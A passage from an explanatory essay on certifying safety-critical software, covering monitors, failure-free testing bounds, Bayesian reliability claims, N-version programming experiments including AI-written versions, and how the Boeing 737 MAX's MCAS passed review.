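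They also admit that nobody has experience of assessing a probability of imperfection. An engineer can estimate how often A fails by running it thousands of times, but there is only one B, and it is either perfect or not. Their 1 per cent is a judgement based on B's simplicity and the thoroughness of its analysis. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

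*Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, by Burns and Littlewood, applies the same reasoning to computers that must finish each task by a deadline. Channel A has all the functions, and engineers measure how long its tasks take. Channel B has only the critical tasks and runs them in a simple fixed pattern, so engineers can calculate an upper limit on the time they need. If A misses a deadline once in 1,000 hours and B has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, both miss the same deadline at most once in 100,000 hours. But if the specified deadline is too late for stable flight, the aircraft can crash even when both channels meet it.

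The same reasoning applies to a monitor that only raises an alarm, but it uses the main channel's failure rate instead of its probability of failure on demand. Suppose the main channel breaks a safety rule once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect. Unsafe behaviour then goes undetected at most once in ten million hours, not counting failures in the sensors that the channel and monitor share.

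### Wrong properties, blind monitors and missing fallbacks

A perfect monitor is of little use if it checks the wrong condition. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer that controlled the movement of fuel was giving the right commands, but a fault stopped them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, since a bad distribution would have shown up much earlier in the flight.

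False alarms can also be dangerous. On 12 May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were struggling to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank. The monitor met its specification, so a proof of its correctness would not have helped the pilots, and a second monitor built to the same specification would have raised the same false alarm.

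These cases suggest taking the properties to monitor from the safety case for the whole system rather than from the monitored component's requirements. Littlewood and Rushby recommend this because such components usually meet their own requirements even when something is wrong in the system around them. Somebody still has to think of the hazard, since a drone's boundary monitor will not prevent it from hitting a crane inside the boundary if the specification omits cranes.

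Other hazards are easy to name but hard to detect. A satellite receiver can establish that a drone is near a boundary, but recognising a child at the roadside usually requires machine learning. The 2021 edition of *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* explains that guards need more assurance than the learned component they watch, and that putting machine learning inside them may make them impossible to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards will need it for perception, and would limit the danger with diverse sensors and several layers of defence. The possibly-perfect-channel result gives little help for such guards, because nobody can plausibly claim that a learned detector will never miss a child.

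Finally, the monitor must have a safe action to trigger. Reactor operators can drop the control rods, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A monitor on an aircraft works best where another system can take over, such as a second source of airspeed data. A fallback for the whole flight control system must be able to fly the aircraft to a runway and land it, possibly in a crosswind with an engine out. A controller that can do all this may be too complex for anyone to call perfect.

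## How much testing a very low failure rate demands

If a flight controller is too complex for anyone to call perfect, an assessor can still try to measure how often it fails. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight-hours, so a good controller should get through any practical test without failing. The assessor therefore needs to know how long a test without failures must last to support the claim that the controller meets this limit.

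### The zero-failure bound

Assume that failures arrive at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is then e^(−rt). If the true rate is r or worse, a clean run of that length happens by luck with a probability of at most e^(−rt). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below r, the assessor needs a run long enough to reduce that probability to 5 per cent:

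e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

For 99 per cent confidence, the multiple is 4.6 instead of 3. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both multiples for the safety grades in IEC 61508. If one failure occurs during the test, the assessor needs about 4.7 ÷ r hours in total to keep 95 per cent confidence.

| Claimed rate | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | One unit running day and night | Fleet flying 15 million hours a year |
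|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 week |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 2 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 200 years |

American rules require 300 hours of flight testing for a new type of turbine engine. Those hours alone cannot support a claim of a failure rate below one in 100 hours.

### Waiting for the first failure

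In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated how long a laboratory should expect to wait for the first failure of a system that just meets this target. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours.

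| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

Developers usually repair a program as they test it, and a *reliability-growth model* uses the history of failures and repairs to predict how reliable the corrected program will be. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of these figures implies that each repair divided the failure probability by about four.

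A controller that reads ten inputs a second reads 360,000 in ten hours, so it can fail on no more than about 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs. On the fitted line, the program reaches that level after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the trend continues down to a failure probability a hundred billion times lower than any the experiment measured.

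Growth models save so little time because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that after 40 failures of a command and control system, its total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures it had reached by then. After 130 failures, the total was 70 times the average reached by that point. They also cite data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

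A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers this the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software, because the earlier failure history can't show whether the latest repair did so. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and restart the count of failure-free hours.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely. If a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testers can fit years of use into a much shorter test. The expected wait falls to 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, 16 months at one a day, and 16 days at one a month. This doesn't help with flight controls, which read their sensors at least ten times a second. Slow systems also tend to do more work on each input, and something has to check every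 answer.

### What a clean run implies about the next one

The 3 ÷ r rule measures how surprising a clean run would be if the design were bad. An assessor would rather know how likely the next stretch of service is to be free of failures. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayes' theorem, which combines what she believed beforehand with what the test showed. They describe her initial belief about the failure rate with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ failure-free hours, her probability that the system will survive another t hours is

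((b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

If she starts with almost no knowledge, a is 1 and b is 0, and the formula reduces to t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Before she can claim an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, she must watch the system run for a billion hours without a failure.

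An assessor with stronger initial beliefs can claim more, but the test contributes little to the claim. With a still equal to 1, the system has an even chance of surviving for a period of b + t₀. To claim an even chance of surviving a million hours after a test of 1,000 hours, she must have believed before the test that the system had an even chance of surviving 999,000 hours.

Such a belief could come from the developer's record. If a method has produced n systems that all met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will do so at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), again assuming no prior knowledge. Eight successes out of eight give 90 per cent. But they doubt that any method has a record this well documented, and a new product may differ from the earlier ones in a way that matters.

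### Adding a cautious prior belief

Experts often know something about a design's failure rate but can't give a full probability distribution for it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, developed a way to use such partial knowledge. An expert may be 99 per cent sure that a protection system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, but have no definite view about the remaining 1 per cent. If she assumes the worst for that 1 per cent, that the system always fails, her overall probability of failure on the next demand is about one in 100. A single successful demand rules out a system that always fails, and further successes make milder faults less likely. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines the expert's partial belief with evidence of failure-free operation, using the worst-case assumptions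 that her belief allows.

Ladkin and Littlewood mention a version of this by Strigini and Povyakalo, who in 2013 used evidence that a program may have no faults at all. An assessor might be 90 per cent sure that a new controller has no fault that could cause a catastrophe. The controller then runs for 10,000 hours without failing. Of 1,000 controllers that looked the same to her at the start, 900 would have no such fault and 100 would be flawed. If the flawed ones fail quickly, the run exposes nearly all of them, and if they fail very slowly, few will fail in the next 10,000 hours either. The worst case is in between, when about half of the remaining flawed controllers fail in each period. Then 950 controllers survive the first run and 925 survive the second, so a controller that has survived the first has a 97 per cent chance of surviving the second, compared with 50 per cent without her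 initial belief.

By the same reasoning, the probability of failure in the next hour is at most about 0.04 ÷ t after t failure-free hours. Reducing that to one in a billion takes about 40 million hours, compared with a billion for an assessor who starts from ignorance. That is far too long for a test before approval, though a fleet flying 15 million hours a year would get there in under three years. If she were 99.9 per cent sure at the start, about 370,000 hours would be enough, or 42 years on one unit. But by the formula for a developer's record, the developer would need 998 earlier successes to make her that sure. As with the possibly perfect channel, the result is an average, and a flawed controller would be more likely to fail.

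### When the arithmetic applies

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote for engineers who want to put their operating hours into a formula and read off a safety grade. In their example, a client has logged about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it in critical equipment. They explain that the formula needs a complete record of failures, as any claim from past service does, and also these conditions:

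- The probability of failure stays constant, and one run does not affect the next.
- Each run starts from a known state, or the analyst can identify and exclude the runs that do not.
- The new use presents exactly the same inputs, with the same frequencies, as the old one.
- Nothing unnoticed in the surroundings affects the result.

An operating system that runs for months between restarts receives a sequence of inputs that will probably never recur, so Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how the client could meet the condition about inputs. A protection system that resets after each demand is a much better candidate.

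A small change in operating conditions can make software fail. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. Operating records usually leave this mode out. If a new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail even if every other input matches the record. One developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite positioning signals, but when the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

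### Targets that tests can reach

Testing can provide most of the evidence when the target is modest. The original target for the main protection software at Sizewell B was one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood reports that the tests available when regulators assessed the software did not represent real demands, and that experts agreed the evidence supported only one in 1,000. A re-examination of the whole plant's safety case found that one in 1,000 was enough. After licensing, engineers ran a statistical test of about 46,000 demands, the scale required for a target of one in 10,000.

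Faster computers have made longer tests practical. Ashmore (2014) reports in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that a test system at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran and checked 320 cases a second on each processor core. To claim with 99 per cent confidence that software fails no more than once in a million demands, a tester needs 4.61 million successful tests, which 32 such cores would finish in eight minutes. In under a day, the same cores could try every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. For software that runs continuously, a claim of no more than one failure in a million hours needs 4.61 million hours of testing.

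Even a rough measurement can improve a design. Ashmore describes engineers who enter an implausibly low failure rate for software, such as 10⁻³¹, in their model of a whole system. The software then appears to add no risk, and they may spend money improving the wrong component.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has changed which claims are feasible, and they reject the fixed numerical limits others have attributed to them. They add that with millions of tests, the main doubts are whether the simulated conditions are realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is right.

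### What airliners' service records establish

Airliners appear to meet their failure-rate targets, even though nobody could have tested them to that level beforehand. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) argues that engineers know how reliable airliners are from the long service records of designs that change slowly, and that formal tests and calculations could not have established that reliability. An earlier paper, *The Aviation Paradox*, sets out the reasoning.

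A test is informative only if it resembles real service in every way that matters, and engineers cannot be sure they have thought of everything that matters. They still argue over which birds to fire into a test engine, how many and how fast. This uncertainty matters little for most products, but it is much larger than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, calls progress towards extreme reliability a "march of nines". To move from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent, engineers must anticipate events that happen once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000.

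On this account, regulators in practice look at how earlier aircraft performed, judge that the changes will do no harm, and expect the new aircraft to be about as reliable. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) describes two habits that make this possible. Manufacturers change designs slowly, and adopted electronic flight controls and new composite materials only after decades of military use. They also investigate failures thoroughly. Investigations of two De Havilland Comet crashes in the 1950s revealed that the aircraft's rectangular windows caused cracks at the corners, which pressure tests had missed.

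A fleet that flies 15 million hours a year logs 300 million hours in 20 years. If it has no catastrophic failure of a given kind in that time, the zero-failure bound supports a rate below one per 100 million hours, which is ten times the target rate for one failure condition. The Concorde regulators allowed one severe accident per ten million hours from all the aircraft's systems together, and the same fleet could support that rate after two years without such an accident. Service can therefore confirm the overall accident rate much sooner than the separate rates engineers calculate for each failure condition.

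Downer treats Concorde as the exception that supports the argument. Its design broke with earlier airliners in many ways, only 14 aircraft entered service, and they had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. It probably was less safe, but a single crash is weak evidence of how much less. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its fatal crash rate runs from one in 9,000 flights to one in two million, and the safer end is close to the recent world average of one in 2.5 to 3 million.

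The best reply to Downer is that a service record applies to a new model only if somebody can show that the changes do not matter, and the record alone is not enough to show this. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that a series of small improvements, each followed by long service, can in principle build justified trust in a very reliable product. But designers have to understand how its parts interact, because strengthening one part of a structure can shift the load to another that was not designed for it. For software, they knew of no accepted way to measure similarity, and asked whether an automatic landing system is similar to an electronic flight control system. Tests and analysis are therefore essential, even in Downer's own account, to justify applying the old record to the new design. Doing this is easier than proving a whole aircraft safe from nothing, so Downer can still be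 right that analysis alone would not be enough.

Aviation may also have changed more than Downer allows. Slayton and Spinardi found in 2016 that many aviation engineers consider the move to composites a radical innovation. Downer replies that this shows how conservative the industry's idea of innovation is. If the engineers are right, analysis deserves more credit, because it helped aviation through a major change without losing its safety record. Littlewood likewise points out that the safety claims made for recent airliners before they entered service have proved correct, but adds that equally competent engineers were wrong about Ariane 5.

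A design without close predecessors has no such record. On Downer's view, anyone trying to make it as reliable as an airliner would have to start almost from the beginning. Nuclear reactors are in a similar position even after decades of use, because they are too few and their designs too varied to test their predicted reliability. Butler and Finelli saw only two options for software that must be extremely reliable, which were to accept a lower target or to stop trying to prove the target by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could have a less strict requirement early in service, provided people openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk. A regulator could then approve a small fleet first and allow more flights as failure-free hours accumulate.

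Frequent updates would undermine that plan, because hours flown on one version count toward the next only if the applicant can show that they still apply. If the maker replaces the software every month, a fleet flying 15 million hours a year logs only 1.25 million hours on each version. Without credit for earlier hours, a month with no failures supports a claimed failure rate no lower than about one in 400,000 hours.

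## Whether agreement between independent designs can replace understanding

An applicant who cannot test one program for long enough might build three instead. Separate teams write the programs from the same specification, and a voting mechanism outputs any answer that at least two of them give. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed this method, called *N-version programming*, in the 1970s. If it worked as they hoped, an assessor could accept a design because separately written programs agreed, without understanding how any of them works.

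### What voting promises

Suppose each of three programs gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 inputs. A system that goes by their majority vote fails when at least two are wrong on the same input. If their failures are independent, any pair fails together once in a million inputs. There are three pairs, so the system fails about three times in a million, which makes it more than 300 times as reliable as one program.

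Butler and Finelli show how the same arithmetic could bring a flight-control program close to aviation's targets. Three programs that run once a second and each fail once in a million inputs would together fail about once in 100 million hours. Testers could support the figure for each program with about 35 days of failure-free running. But the result holds only if the programs fail independently. If they don't, the chance of a system failure in any hour could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

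### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption by asking students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads radar echoes as points on a plane, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities exposed by an earlier experiment.

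The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each received fifteen sample inputs with correct answers, and each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson drew a different set of cases for every program to avoid filtering out the same faults from all of them. The experiment produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine.

They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference. Twenty-three programs, including six that never failed, were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The worst failed 9,656 times.

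Given those individual failure rates, independence predicts about 126 cases on which two or more programs fail together. There were 1,255.

| Programs failing on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The total is about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence. Contact between classmates is unlikely to explain the excess, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities.

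Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. One condition was whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and zero if it is at an end. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers.

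Voting still removed about 94 per cent of the failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 700 per million cases for a single program and 40 per million for a group of three. But if the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, the average group of three would have failed only about once in a million cases.

### The critics and the reply

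Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the experiment as a test of their method. They called it a small classroom exercise without a disciplined development process, and Avizienis and Lyu thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, six teams wrote an aircraft control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

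Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not measure independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Some of the faults behind their joint failures were in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. The Los Angeles study had not published the statistics needed to check for such failures. Knight and Leveson's programs also failed less often than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments that reported failure rates. A NASA team that included Kelly analysed twenty programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

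The NASA result is the best answer to the complaint about method. The complaint about scale is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson used programs of 327 to 1,004 lines and accepted that their result might not extend to other applications. But the critics' programs were also small by industrial standards, so neither side had evidence about large systems.

Joseph also objected to the definition of failure. If two programs fail on the same input but give different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority and can report a fault instead of passing on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it gives no answer when one is needed. Which of them is right depends on what the system controls. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed, which stops the trains safely, but an aircraft's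 main flight controls cannot safely shut down in flight.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even when the programmers who wrote them never communicate. They imagine a large population of programmers who could have been given the job. An input's difficulty is the fraction of these programmers whose programs would get it wrong, and difficulty varies between inputs.

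Suppose that in every million inputs, 990,000 are easy and nobody gets them wrong. The other 10,000 are hard, and a tenth of programmers get each one wrong. An average program then fails on 1,000 inputs in a million, or one in 1,000, the same rate as before. But all of its failures are on hard inputs, where a second program also has a one-in-ten chance of failing. The two fail together on 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100 inputs in a million, compared with one if their failures were independent. Three programs that decide by majority vote fail on about 280, compared with three if their failures were independent. Voting therefore makes the system less than four times as reliable, rather than about 300 times.

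On any particular input, the two programs in this model do fail independently. The dependence appears because a failure of the first is a sign that the input is hard. In general, for two programs drawn from the same population,

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + (variance of difficulty)

Independence therefore holds only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. They had no measurements of difficulty, so they calculated the consequences of plausible patterns. In one pattern, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the voted system needs seventeen versions to get below one failure in a billion. The formula that assumes independence gives five.

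Adding more versions can make failure more likely. If 60 per cent of programmers get an input wrong, a single program fails on it with probability 0.6, and a majority vote among three fails with probability 0.648. As the group grows, a wrong majority becomes almost certain.

### Forcing the versions to differ

The formula assumes that both programs come from the same population. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extend the model to teams that must use different methods, and find that this makes simultaneous failures less likely. The effect depends on whether the inputs that are hard under one method are also hard under the other.

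In the example, suppose the second team uses a different method that also has 10,000 hard inputs per million, and a tenth of the programs written with it fail on each of them. If half of these inputs are also hard for the first method, the two programs fail together on 50 inputs in a million instead of 100. If none are, the programs never fail together, which is better than the one in a million that independence predicts. Littlewood likewise shows in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that forced diversity can in theory do better than independence.

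It is difficult to show that programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with joint failures once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an assessor who took this as proof of independence would claim about three system failures in 100 million hours. The true rate would be more than 300 times higher. Experiments can therefore show that programs are dependent, but they can't establish independence at the failure rates aviation requires. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concluded from the research up to then that diversity clearly brings some improvement, but that there was no agreement on how much. It also concluded that the reliability of a particular diverse system remained hard to evaluate.

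### Dissimilar computers at Airbus

Airbus has used the idea in airliners since the A310. Two separately written programs on different microprocessors control that aircraft's slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. The system compares their outputs continuously and disconnects after a set delay if they differ by too much. The crew can then continue the flight and land using backup procedures, so nobody has to decide which program is right.

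The A320 extended dissimilarity to the main flight controls. It has two types of flight-control computer, with different processors, and each computer runs a command program and a separately written monitoring program. If the two programs disagree, that computer disengages and another takes over. A fault in one program should therefore disable at most one type of computer, unless the other type has the same fault or one triggered by the same conditions.

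Regulators give this arrangement limited credit. Software has no assigned failure probability, so an applicant can't multiply the versions' failure probabilities together. DO-178C treats the protection from dissimilar versions as usually impossible to measure, and as an addition to the normal verification of each version. An applicant can gain some relief by pairing a level A monitor with a level C main channel, but only if the applicant shows that the two are independent.

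Airbus's service record cannot settle how much dissimilarity contributes to safety, because the same programs also went through aviation's full development process.

### Versions written by AI

Few companies can afford to write a large program three times, but AI coding tools have made extra versions cheap. In 2026, two groups measured whether these AI-written versions fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification. They used 23 language models in five coding tools and asked each for three versions, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200-case acceptance test. Across a million cases, two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

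Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three and took the majority answer.

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number evaluated | 48 | 17,296 |
| Average failures per million cases | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Failures of the worst | 10,469 | 419 |

They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But the averages depend heavily on one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all the failures. Removing it would reduce the average number of failures for single programs from 387 to about 173 without any voting. Voting is a good way to neutralise such an outlier when nobody knows which program it is, but a longer acceptance test would probably have caught this one, since it failed about one case in 100.

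Voting did much less against the mistake that many programs shared. Two of the fifteen conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault could wrongly report that these points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6. The fault appeared in all three languages and in programs from several tools. Groups of three that failed at least once averaged 416 failures, and the maximum was 419, so most of them were probably failing on the same few hundred inputs.

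Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave twelve models 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of instruction, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. They counted a program as reliable on a problem only if it passed every remaining test. Average reliability was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five.

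They also calculated how much voting would have gained if failures had been independent. Groups of three programs achieved 0.43 of that gain and groups of five achieved 0.44. When every program in a group came from the same model, the figures were 0.27 and 0.24. Changing the programming language helped a little, but changing the style of instruction made almost no difference. This fits Littlewood and Miller's argument, since different inputs are probably hard for different models, while changing the instruction doesn't change the model.

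No combination of models beat the best single one. GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98, and its pairing with GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the combinations, reached 0.97. Someone who can identify the best model may therefore do better using it alone. The twelve models did not include the largest available, and contest problems are much smaller than a flight-control program, so the exact figures may not carry over. Nogueira and colleagues argue that clearly specified problems like these are a best case for independence. Real projects add ambiguous requirements, which are another cause of shared failures among the versions.

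### One specification for every version

If the specification is wrong, every version that follows it will be wrong in the same way, just as one mistaken specification can undermine both legs of a two-legged argument. Three teams could each correctly implement the spoiler requirement that fails on a flooded runway, and the voter would detect no disagreement.

Voting also tends to make the specification more detailed, because a voter can compare answers only if the programs produce them in the same form, at the same moment and to the same precision. The added detail leaves less room for misunderstanding but makes the programs more alike. The specification in the Los Angeles aircraft study ran to 64 pages and set out algorithms as well as results. It also required the programs to compare intermediate values, which the researchers acknowledged restricted the programmers' choices. Knight and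 Leveson's specification was about six pages and left the algorithms open, but the programs written from it still failed together.

Writing separate specifications is a remedy only if the people who write them think differently. Kelly and Avizienis tried three specifications in three languages, but the same person wrote them all. Sizewell B's designers went further and paired the software with hardware simple enough that it might be perfect, so Littlewood and Rushby's calculation does not have to assume that the two fail independently.

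Diversity is therefore most useful against mistakes that only one team makes. Voting removed 94 per cent of failures in Knight and Leveson's programs, which would be an excellent result for a program that must fail less than once in 10,000 inputs. It would support a claim of one failure in a billion hours much less, because the remaining failures are shared and nobody can measure how rare they are. To get more from diversity, an assessor has to find out which parts of the problem are hard and whether the teams' methods differ on those parts, which takes some understanding of the designs. Knight and Leveson made a similar point about hardware, whose designers look for the causes of common failures and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make duplicate parts fail differently.

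## How the 737 MAX flight control system passed review

The FAA certified the design of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. But a piece of its flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), read only one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused MCAS to push the noses of two of these aircraft down repeatedly until they crashed, killing 346 people.

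### What MCAS did and why Boeing added it

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an airliner's tail. Pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing a control column, which moves the elevators hinged to the stabiliser's rear edge. To avoid holding a steady force on the column, they can "trim" the aircraft by tilting the whole stabiliser with an electric motor. MCAS tilted the stabiliser automatically, pushing the nose down when the sensor showed a high angle of attack.

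The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the need for MCAS to the engines. In 2011, facing competition from a more efficient Airbus, Boeing chose to modify the existing 737, whose wings sit too low for larger engines. It mounted the new engines further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled. In a steadily tightening high-speed turn, the control column's resistance slackened as the pilot pulled, but FAA rules require a smooth transition. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

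The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed. Boeing extended it to low speeds after finding in flight tests that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall, when the wing is at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. At half the speed, the air exerts only about a quarter of the force on a stabiliser tilted by the same amount, so the stabiliser must move much further to have the same effect. After the change, MCAS could move the stabiliser more than four times as far, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

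### The hazard grade and the four-second pilot

Boeing graded the loss of MCAS as minor and a more serious MCAS failure as hazardous, one step below catastrophic. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so a design that relied on one sensor was allowed.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review also questioned how Boeing met the limit of one hazardous failure in 10 million flight-hours. Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. With that factor, the system could fail once in 10,000 hours and still comply. The review team thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight-test cases, not for reducing a calculated risk.

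The grade depended on pilots reacting quickly. FAA guidance told test pilots to allow about one second to recognise a malfunction and three more before responding. Boeing used those four seconds to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. A pilot who took eight seconds would have 2.2 degrees to overcome.

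The review team found no studies to support the assumption that pilots recognize and react to a malfunction within four seconds. The three seconds allowed for reacting date back decades, to when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took much longer, even for events they were expecting. Yet applicants had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

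Boeing also had its own evidence against the assumption. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. This shows that a professional test pilot could respond slowly, but not how often pilots would. Boeing cited the result in internal documents from 2015 to 2018. According to the House Committee, Boeing never told the FAA about it because no rule specifically required it to.

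Boeing also concluded that several MCAS activations would be no worse than one, on the assumption that the crew would trim the aircraft back after each. If MCAS tilted the stabiliser 2 degrees each time and the crew restored only 1.5, the aircraft would be 5 degrees out of trim after ten activations, even though no single activation was hard to handle. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, a Boeing engineer wrote that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with "a large mistrim" over time, but did not think it was a safety issue.

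### Who learned of the change

In 2013 Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. They warned in their notes that emphasising it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS internally and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also moved the stabiliser automatically. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing's engineers had another reason not to consider MCAS novel, since a military tanker already used a version of it. But the tanker's version differed in important ways, and the review team thought Boeing should have presented the 737's version to the FAA as new.

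The rules for modifying a certified aircraft made the angle-of-attack sensors easy to overlook. Applicants had to examine each change and the areas it affected. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so applicants did not have to examine them, even though they affected MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that applicants also examine whatever affects a change.

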